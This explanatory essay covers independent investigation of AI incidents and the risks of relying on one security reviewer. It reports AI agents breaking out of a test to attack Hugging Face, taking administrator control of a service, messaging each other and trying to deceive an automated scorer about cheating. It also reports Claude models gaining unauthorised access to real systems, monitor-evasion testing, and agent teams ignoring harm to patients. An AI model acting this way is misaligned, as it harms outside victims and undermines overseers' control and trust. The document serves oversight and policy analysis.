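OpenAI published its 37-page report on the same day. It covers much of what the outsiders could not examine, but no outsider had the same freedom to check it.

| | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Mostly 7 to 13 July | April to August |
| Evidence | About 1,300 transcripts, over 70,000 messages and files, and talks with nine researchers | OpenAI's own systems, records and staff |
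| Why agents attacked Hugging Face | Mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so they could disguise their cheating | To find or steal solutions |
| Missed warnings | Out of scope | Describes several and admits that some could have led to an earlier response |
| Planned fixes | Out of scope | Containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response |

The two explanations of the motive lead to different remedies. If the agents wanted solutions, hiding the solutions better would help. But according to Wijk and colleagues, agents had found a way to generate the answers before the attack and believed the scorer would disqualify them for cheating, although OpenAI had never set it up to check how they got an answer. If that is right, OpenAI also has to deal with agents that make great efforts to deceive whoever judges their work. OpenAI had read the outsiders' drafts, but the outsiders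 did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so they could not challenge its explanation beforehand.

OpenAI has disclosed more about the warnings. In late May, about six weeks before the attack, an internal team noticed messages between agents, as well as forbidden internet access. In early July, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise how significant the agents' message board was. The tests resumed two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act as well as to notice.

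OpenAI's on-call response staff advised on 27 June against stopping the tests, but the company does not identify who approved the restart on 7 July. It is reviewing its response to such incidents separately. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, adds that OpenAI left out the exact instructions it gave the agents, and that Hugging Face's account of the attack contained more technical evidence. OpenAI hired outside advisers, including CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's lawyers rather than investigating on the public's behalf.

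OpenAI also claims that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but a monitor designed after an attack should be able to catch it. In October, METR reported a better test, in which one of its employees and one of Redwood's spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

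### What METR had asked for

METR published a proposal for such investigations on 28 July, a day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to keep systematic records of incidents in which agents act against their users' or developers' intentions. It also wants independent researchers to lead the investigations of the worst incidents, or at least review them in depth.

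Some of the proposed questions are about the behaviour: which models were involved, which safeguards were on, how the agents reasoned, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. The rest are about its cause, including whether particular training had rewarded the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address it.

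To answer them, investigators would need to:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour
- see complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident
- interview staff
- search the training data for similar behaviour.

For the most thorough investigations, METR would also like to remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour disappears. It acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower one first to establish basic facts.

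The access OpenAI gave METR in August was close to that narrower version. METR had transcripts and interviews, but it could not run the main model, investigate the training or assess the fixes. A first report like this is worth having if a second one follows. Otherwise the company gets credit for an outside investigation while leaving the hardest questions to its own staff.

The August report also offers some useful rules for publication. Before they started, the investigators secured the right to describe their terms. They also marked paraphrased quotations and put a statement about redactions on the front page. A fixed publication date and a list of permitted reasons for redaction would have strengthened their position. A company should be able to withhold an unrepaired security flaw, but it should have to explain why it needs to remove a sentence about its own decisions.

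### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic has agreed to broader terms for METR's investigation of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The investigation will initially last eight weeks. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it needs, although both sides must agree to any extension.

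Preparing for METR had already led staff to the missed transcripts that contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then widened its search from about 141,000 transcripts to about 481 million. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

Finding all four incidents again is only weak evidence that there are no more. A search that misses half of all such incidents would still have a 1 in 16 chance of finding all four, and Anthropic knew what these four looked like when it designed the search. METR could test the search better by planting a few altered transcripts among the 481 million.

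Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later reran Claude Mythos 5 from points within its transcript, adding clearer signs that the systems were real. The model still took harmful actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now believes that its models were reckless and interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. It regrets relying so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

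Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of inferring bad intentions from a harmful action alone. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* warns against this and notes that closer study of alarming behaviour has mostly turned up benign explanations. To avoid either mistake, investigators need to run the model again, which METR could not do with OpenAI's main model. OpenAI had good reason to lock that model away, but it could have kept a copy on an isolated machine for investigators to use.

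METR does not appear to have published its findings on the Anthropic incidents by early December.

### Proposals for a public investigator

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI argue that investigations should not depend on a company's consent. According to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, they want Congress to create a federal body modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board that could compel documents and testimony and had the expertise to examine AI systems. It could bring in outside specialists such as METR. To protect companies, it would investigate only incidents that met clear criteria, keep to the subject of each incident, and keep certain information confidential. It would also take priority over other agencies so that a company did not face several investigations of the same facts.

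Existing political inquiries do not fill this gap. *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*, by midian182, reports that Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack, due by 1 October, and that Senator Richard Blumenthal sent a separate letter. Senators can force a company to explain itself in public, but their staff are not equipped to analyse 1,300 transcripts. House members have proposed security audits by accredited auditors and federal powers to halt AI models, according to an article on Rep. Lieu's website. Those measures might prevent or stop an incident, but they would not establish why it happened.

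A public body with the NTSB's powers would have avoided the main weaknesses of the August investigation. OpenAI could not have chosen the dates, kept its own decisions out of scope or threatened to withhold access from future investigations. But the comparison with aviation has limits.

AI incidents can be harder to notice than plane crashes. OpenAI took a week to discover that its agents had attacked another company, and Anthropic took about seven months to find one of its incidents. Even with legal deadlines for reporting, an investigating body that relied only on companies' reports would learn of many incidents late or not at all. It should therefore also accept reports from employees and victims.

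Money and equipment would be another difficulty. OpenAI supplied all $400,000 of the computing that the August investigation used in six days. A public investigator would need its own computing budget and secure facilities for running a dangerous model. It would also have to work faster than the NTSB, which often takes more than a year to investigate a major accident. By then an AI company may have replaced the model several times. The NTSB usually publishes a preliminary factual report within about a month, and an AI investigator could do the same.

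The investigator should also be separate from any government body that tests or regulates AI. The AI Security Institute's agents went outside the bounds of a test the institute had designed, and the same could happen at a similar American institute.

Such a body seems worth creating, even though it could not solve detection. Until it exists, an owner can give up some control by signing an agreement with an investigator before anything goes wrong. The agreement should let the investigator set the dates and choose the records, and require the owner to keep the models involved in working order. It should also let victims send their evidence directly to the investigator. Hugging Face's records, for example, were valuable because OpenAI did not control them.

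### Returning the findings to the safety case

An investigation should end by identifying the claim or assumption that failed. In OpenAI's case, one failed assumption was that the test environment would contain the agents, and another was that staff would recognise the danger and stop the tests if containment failed. New network controls address the first assumption but do little about the second, so OpenAI should also identify who approved the restart on 7 July.

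OpenAI's fixes went through its Safety Advisory Group and the foundation board's Safety and Security Committee. Outsiders then had a chance to check one of the fixes through the October test. It would be better to assign an outside checker to every major fix, including changes to who may stop a test.

At the hospital, the investigator asks each side for its records separately and compares them. The manufacturer's log shows where the AI ranked each image, but only the hospital's imaging records show which scanner took it. Of the 1,000 urgent images, 200 came from the make of scanner that the safety case excludes. A network change had started sending images from those scanners to the AI.

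Five of the six delays were among those 200 images. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of five or more delays in 200 images would be about two in a million. The challengers had raised a doubt about scanners before the AI went into use, so the investigator was testing an existing doubt rather than searching the data for a pattern. The register listed that doubt as "Removed" because the hospital had limited the ranking to one make of scanner, but nobody had checked that anything enforced the limit.

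The work then falls to several people:

- The hospital's clinical safety officer corrects the safety case, and the IT department blocks images from the excluded scanners.
- The manufacturer changes its software to reject images from any make that a customer has not approved.
- The challenger who raised the doubt tries to send an excluded image through, to see whether the block works.
- A new appraiser reviews the revised case, because the first one accepted the limit without asking how it worked.
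- The medical director decides whether to lift the evening check.

The director should not lift it yet. The sixth delay involved an image from the approved make. Adding the 800 approved images to the 3,100 from earlier tests gives one miss in 3,900, with an upper bound of about 1.2 in 1,000. The hospital's claim of fewer than 1 miss in 1,000 is therefore still unsupported, even with the excluded scanners blocked. The hospital would need about 850 more urgent images without a miss to support the claim, which would take roughly eleven weeks at 80 a week.

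The investigator leaves the fixes to the hospital and the manufacturer, and returns after three months to report which recommendations they have carried out. Like the investigator, the NTSB cannot impose its recommendations, but it publishes whether it finds each response acceptable. The hospital changed its network and the manufacturer's software accepted the images without a warning, so the two organisations' lawyers have to settle who pays for the delays.

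## Why no single person, body or tool should settle every security question

A universal security oracle is a person, team, body or tool whose word people take as final on whether any system is secure. Even an excellent expert does badly in that role. The hospital now relies on an appraiser, challengers, an appeal panel and an outside investigator, though some of its managers would probably prefer one trusted expert to decide whether each system is secure.

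### How an oracle arises without a plan

Organisations rarely intend to give one person, body or tool the final say on security. Suppose a hospital's chief security officer approves the network that carries X-rays after checking it carefully and competently. A year later, a manager wants to connect a new supplier to the network and asks only whether the officer has signed. Colleagues with doubts keep quiet because the officer knows more than they do, so the officer's approval ends the discussion, though the officer never asked for that power.

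An evaluator can become the single authority because everyone cites it. METR publishes a chart of the longest software tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long a human programmer would need. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin complains that the whole field now treats the chart as a bellwether, although METR has openly listed ways in which its tasks are unrealistic. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) points out that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 came with a range of 5 to 66 hours, and that METR staff warned people not to rely on it too heavily.

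By September 2026, the ChinaTalk podcast's *ModelTalk* was listing "METR's monopoly on trust" among its topics. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR itself warned that Anthropic's redactions forced the public to trust METR's judgement more than is ideal.

Once a company has set up an AI model to review one project's code, using it on nine more costs little. People gradually stop reading the code it has approved, so nobody checks its judgments. Sometimes there is no practical alternative to relying on AI. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had only six days, so they let an AI model do most of their reading.

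### What one reviewer can cover

A verdict on security applies only to the system, version and threats that the reviewer examined, and careful reviewers state those limits. METR (2025) reviewed an argument about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 that extended to later models only within a stated scope. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the risk that AI agents inside four companies might start running without human knowledge between 16 February and 16 March. The companies have since replaced many of the models involved, so citing the report in December as a verdict on current models would go beyond what it covers.

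Evaluators also have different expertise. CEPA, a think tank, notes that METR specialises in testing whether AI systems can replicate on their own and Apollo Research in testing for deception, while the UK's AI Security Institute does not cover every kind of threat. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, doubts that any single outside evaluator could set global standards. At the hospital, someone who can break into the network may not know whether a faint shadow on an X-ray is urgent.

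An evaluator has limited time even within its specialism. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR had around 35 employees and was struggling to hire researchers. It had secured about $71 million in commitments over six months, and its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was short of talent rather than money. In a statement quoted in Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* (2026), Barnes wrote that METR and similar groups felt "woefully under-resourced" and were struggling to run all the assessments that companies and governments wanted.

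In October Anthropic gave six METR researchers access comparable to an employee's. Jacob Krell, who works for a security company, said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier AI laboratory, because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Six people can still answer a narrow question well, but outsiders may read their silence on everything else as approval.

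### The arithmetic of shared error

A shared error is a mistake that several reviewers all make because they have the same data, methods, training or interests. Shared errors limit how useful a second opinion can be.

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of serious faults. If their misses are independent, 1% of serious faults (0.1 × 0.1) get past both. Independence means the second reviewer is no more likely than usual to miss a fault that the first missed. That is unlikely if the reviewers trained together, read the same documents or use the same tool.

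Correlation measures how closely their misses coincide. At 0 the misses are independent, and at 1 the two reviewers miss exactly the same faults. If each misses a share p of faults and the correlation is ρ, the probability that both miss a fault is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

The first term is the probability under independence. The second is the covariance, which equals the correlation multiplied by p(1 − p), the variance of a yes-or-no outcome. With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the probability that both reviewers miss is 0.01 + 0.045 = 0.055, or 5.5%. The second reviewer is still worth having, but catches 45% of the first reviewer's misses instead of the 90% expected under independence.

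Adding more reviewers may barely help if they tend to miss the same faults. Suppose each reviewer has a 10% chance of missing any given fault, and that on half of all faults every reviewer reaches the same verdict, right or wrong, while on the other half they judge independently. The verdicts of any two reviewers then have a correlation of 0.5. Two reviewers together miss 5.5% of faults, three miss 5.05%, and ten still miss about 5%.

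Suppose ten hospitals use software with the same fault. If one reviewer checks all ten in the same way, there is a 10% chance that the fault goes unnoticed everywhere. If ten independent reviewers check one hospital each, the average number of misses is the same, but the chance that all ten miss the fault is one in ten billion. Any reviewer who finds it can warn the other hospitals.

Separate reviewers are safer than a single reviewer only if they warn one another about the faults they find. Suppose ten hospitals each have their own reviewer, and each reviewer independently has a 90% chance of finding a fault. If they don't share their findings, there is only a 35% chance that all ten will find it (0.9¹⁰), so at least one hospital would probably keep the fault. A single reviewer working for all ten hospitals would have a 90% chance of finding it everywhere.

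### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

In the 1980s some engineers hoped to make software more reliable by having several people write the same program separately, running all the versions and taking a majority vote. This works best if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

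Knight and Leveson gave one specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students had instructions not to discuss the work, and every program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

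The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, at least two programs failed. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on only about 126 tests. On two tests, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and the early analysis found that every shared fault had occurred at both universities. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. The student with the most experience in this kind of programming made several of the same mistakes as others.

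A second program was still very useful. The published counts imply that an average program failed on about 700 tests in a million, while an average pair failed together on about 13. If failures had been independent, the average pair would have failed together on fewer than one. For two programs with the average failure rate, a correlation of only 0.02 is enough to produce 13 joint failures. When two programs, or two excellent reviewers, each fail with a very small probability p, the chance of both failing independently is p², which is so tiny that even a slight correlation accounts for most joint failures.

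The experiment used one problem, short programs and mostly inexperienced programmers, so its figures may not carry over to other software. Knight and Leveson concluded only that the method may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it never works. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for systems that must almost never fail. Multiplying two tiny failure rates for such a system relies on that untested assumption.

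### AI judges that make the same mistakes

Many AI developers use language models to judge other models' answers, and some combine several judges into a panel. Even judges from different companies may make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A model acting as judge also overrated models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too.

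In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine AI judges from seven model families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 people. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if the judges were independent. The panel scored 72.0%, and its best member scored 71.8% alone. On two similar sets of questions, the best member beat the panel.

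Researchers express the loss as an effective number of judges, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the actual number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. This many independent judges would have an equally precise average error rate, but the formula does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) applies it to several panels that chose the better of two answers.

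| Panel | Judges | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open models, each with two prompts | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: six frontier and five small open models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The three frontier judges in the third row were each right more than 90% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The formula for two reviewers gives nearly the same result. With a miss rate of 8% and a correlation of 0.56, two judges err together on 4.8% of items, about 7.4 times the 0.64% expected if they were independent.

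These studies are limited evidence about security because the judges were comparing answers or classifying sentences, not looking for flaws in a system. Some of Kohli's items were ambiguous enough to divide the human judges, so part of the apparent shared error may be reasonable disagreement with the majority. The correlation between two security reviewers could be higher or lower than 0.5, but an owner who has not measured it has no good reason to assume it is zero.

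### Access that attracts attackers and pressure

If every company trusts the same evaluator, that evaluator holds secrets from all of them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies use them. An attacker who broke into METR might learn things that would otherwise require breaking into all four companies.

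In February METR (2026) published an account of its security, which included strong login checks, managed computers and restricted access to models. The following month, an attacker stole a key to public AI models from a server outside these controls. According to METR (2026), a researcher had been running AI agents on a personal cloud server behind a login page. AI had written much of the software, which contained a flaw that silently switched the login off. The attacker found the server, asked one of the agents for the key and got it.

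The attacker used it for three weeks and spent about $600,000 in credits that the developer had given METR. METR was slow to notice because its ordinary evaluations also use huge amounts of credit and produce many error messages. The credits were free, so no bill arrived, and there was no way to set a spending limit.

The attack in May was part of a wider campaign. METR had received a tip that hackers were targeting it, possibly to gain access to frontier models. The hackers scanned its public services, tried stolen passwords and sent deceptive messages to staff. METR had mistakenly exposed an entry point in its public website, where a bug gave access to unpublished test results, including some sensitive material that should not have been in the database. METR took the vulnerable service offline, then restored it after a few days without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher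 found it and told METR, which paid a reward.

METR believes that the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either incident, and its security consultant checked its findings on the March theft. METR has since hired a security lead and separated its public services from its internal systems. The incidents show why evaluators, too, need outside reviewers, since METR had examined its own systems during an attack and still missed a bug that a stranger found. They are not evidence that METR is unusually careless, because few organisations publish so much about their own mistakes.

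Splitting access among several evaluators gives attackers more places to try. Suppose each evaluator has a 5% chance of a serious breach in a year. If one evaluator serves four companies, all four have a 5% chance of losing secrets together. With four independent evaluators serving one company each, the chance of at least one breach rises to about 19%, but a breach of all four becomes very unlikely. The split helps only if each evaluator sees no more than its work requires and the smaller ones can afford good security.

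A company that wants a softer verdict can also apply pressure more effectively when everyone depends on one evaluator, because it has only one organisation to influence. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said evaluators have to stay on companies' "good side" because access is voluntary. Some testers said they now had days instead of weeks for testing, and often had to share a single connection and its usage cap with other testers.

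If one person, body or tool settles every security question, there may be nobody independent to hear an appeal. The people qualified to overrule it may all have trained under it, worked for it or relied on its verdicts to approve systems. An appeal panel of these people would be reviewing its own judgement, even if the owner had written the appeal procedure carefully.

### When many reviewers leave nobody responsible

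Dividing authority can go badly wrong because each reviewer may assume that somebody else has dealt with the problem, as the organisations that checked the Nimrod's safety case did. With a single authority, people at least know whom to contact and whom to hold responsible.

AI agents can behave in the same way. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked either a single agent or a team of one manager and eight programmers to build software that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. The researchers measured the share of cases each program caught.

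With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with two other capable models and 5 points or less with two weaker ones. Agents in teams tested the complete program less often. When they saw that it would harm patients, they were more likely to ignore the problem or leave it to another agent. Differences in whether anyone tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it accounted for 84% of the gap.

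Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several remedies. When they named one programmer as safety lead, responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it, the share of cases caught rose by about 26 percentage points. With both a safety lead and a written safety specification, it rose by 32. Telling all eight programmers that they were personally responsible did not reliably close the gap, and neither did making them send every safety concern to the manager.

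The result partly supports the objection, because sharing responsibility among everyone did not work. But sending every concern to one manager, the experiment's closest equivalent to an oracle, also failed. This may be partly because the manager could read the code but not edit it. The safety lead had authority over one project and could fix its problems.

The evidence is limited. All the agents were Claude models, and the safety lead alone worked unevenly with two of the five. In a second task, a system for recommending news, the gap was smaller and the agents' behaviour explained less of it. A higher score also reflects a choice about how many people to treat, since a program that treated everyone would catch every case. A team of AI agents is at best a rough guide to how hospital staff behave.

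Still, the experiment suggests a sensible answer to the objection, which is to give each decision one accountable holder without giving anyone authority over every question. The medical director answers for using the X-ray ranking, the appraiser for the finding on the evidence, and the IT manager for the block on excluded scanners. After an accident, an investigator can ask each of them about their particular decision. The AI Security Institute's agents had open internet access partly because nobody made sure that an old judgement about it was reconsidered in time. A named person with a date for reviewing that judgement would have helped more than a more senior expert.

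### Limits, expiry dates and a register

Every verdict should list the system and version it covers, the threats the reviewer examined, those left out, and the date or event after which the verdict no longer applies. METR did part of this in its May review of Anthropic's risk report, where it named the models covered and the kind of change to the report's text that would require a new review.

An expiry date also lets an owner start with a modest claim. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain that the owner of a conventional system can first seek confidence in one year of use, when only a few copies are running, and then use that year's record to support a claim about the next. If engineers already have strong reasons to believe the system is free of faults, 10,000 hours of testing without a failure can support about 100,000 hours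 of use. Without such reasons, a failure-free record gives only about an even chance of running for the same number of hours again without a failure.

Bloomfield and Rushby warn that AI may not qualify for the more generous calculation because nobody understands well enough how it works. Verdicts on AI systems should therefore expire sooner or rest on a simpler safeguard, such as the hospital's evening check.

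The hospital can put its verdicts in a register:

| Question | Who decides | What the verdict covers | When it expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| May the hospital use the ranking? | Medical director | Adult patients, the approved make of scanner, with the evening check | After twelve months |
| Does the evidence support the claimed miss rate? | Appraiser | The current software, without deliberate tampering | At the next software update, or the fourth delay in 1,000 urgent images |
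| Could an attacker alter images or rankings? | Outside security tester | The hospital's network, but not the manufacturer's | After six months, or at any network change |
| Does the block on excluded scanners work? | Challenger who raised the doubt | Every route by which images reach the AI | At any network change |

If the last row had existed earlier, the network change that let in images from the excluded scanners would have prompted somebody to check the limit. The register should also specify what happens when a verdict expires. At the hospital, staff keep or resume the evening check until the person responsible renews the verdict. Without a fallback like this, managers will extend expired verdicts to avoid disruption.

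A board can use the column of names to find questions that nobody owns. If the same name appears in every row, the safety case probably relies on one person, body or tool to settle every security question.

### Different methods and a rule for disagreement

Reviewers from different organisations can still make the same errors. Hossain and colleagues found that frontier AI judges from different companies shared errors about as strongly as judges from the same company. Adding a new type of tool may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of automated judge and found that they erred in many of the same places, though it tested only two of the latter.

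The hospital should choose reviewers who check different things. A radiologist can reread a sample of images, a statistician can compare the test images with the manufacturer's lists, and a security tester can try to tamper with the queue. An AI reviewer can add a fourth check. Good reviewers are scarce, so the hospital should use several of these checks where one missed fault could harm many patients, and a single reviewer for minor matters.

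The owner can also measure how much two reviewers' errors overlap. Hossain and colleagues recommend doing this for AI judges with a small set of examples whose correct answers are known. For human reviewers, the owner could plant 100 known faults in a copy of the system. If each reviewer misses ten and they share one miss, their errors look independent. If they share five or six, the correlation is around 0.5. This estimate is rough because there are so few misses.

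Reviewers with different methods will sometimes disagree, and a majority vote is a poor way to decide who is right. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to a panel of six frontier models, they doubled the panel's independent information, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time on one set of questions, compared with 93.3% for three frontier judges from different companies. Weaker reviewers can outvote stronger ones who are right, so they are more useful for raising doubts that somebody then has to answer than for casting votes.

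Railways and aircraft have used a simpler rule, which is to fall back to a safe state when two programs disagree. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two separately written programs controlled the signals, and the lights turned red if the programs disagreed. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings, and the system disconnected if their results differed by too much for too long. The aircraft could still land safely without that system.

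The hospital can adopt a similar rule for when two reviewers disagree. The more cautious verdict applies until the person named in the register settles the matter in writing, which they must do within five working days. The hospital has to define "cautious" in advance. A red signal stops a train safely, but switching off the X-ray ranking would delay urgent patients, so the cautious option at this hospital is to keep the ranking and the evening check.

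The rule will delay some sound systems. If two reviewers each wrongly object to 5% of sound systems, and do so independently, almost 10% will face at least one mistaken objection. The five-day limit keeps these delays short.

A rule for handling disagreement can't catch a fault that every reviewer misses. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been wrong. The hospital should therefore also have someone check a random sample of unanimous verdicts, using a method that none of the reviewers used.
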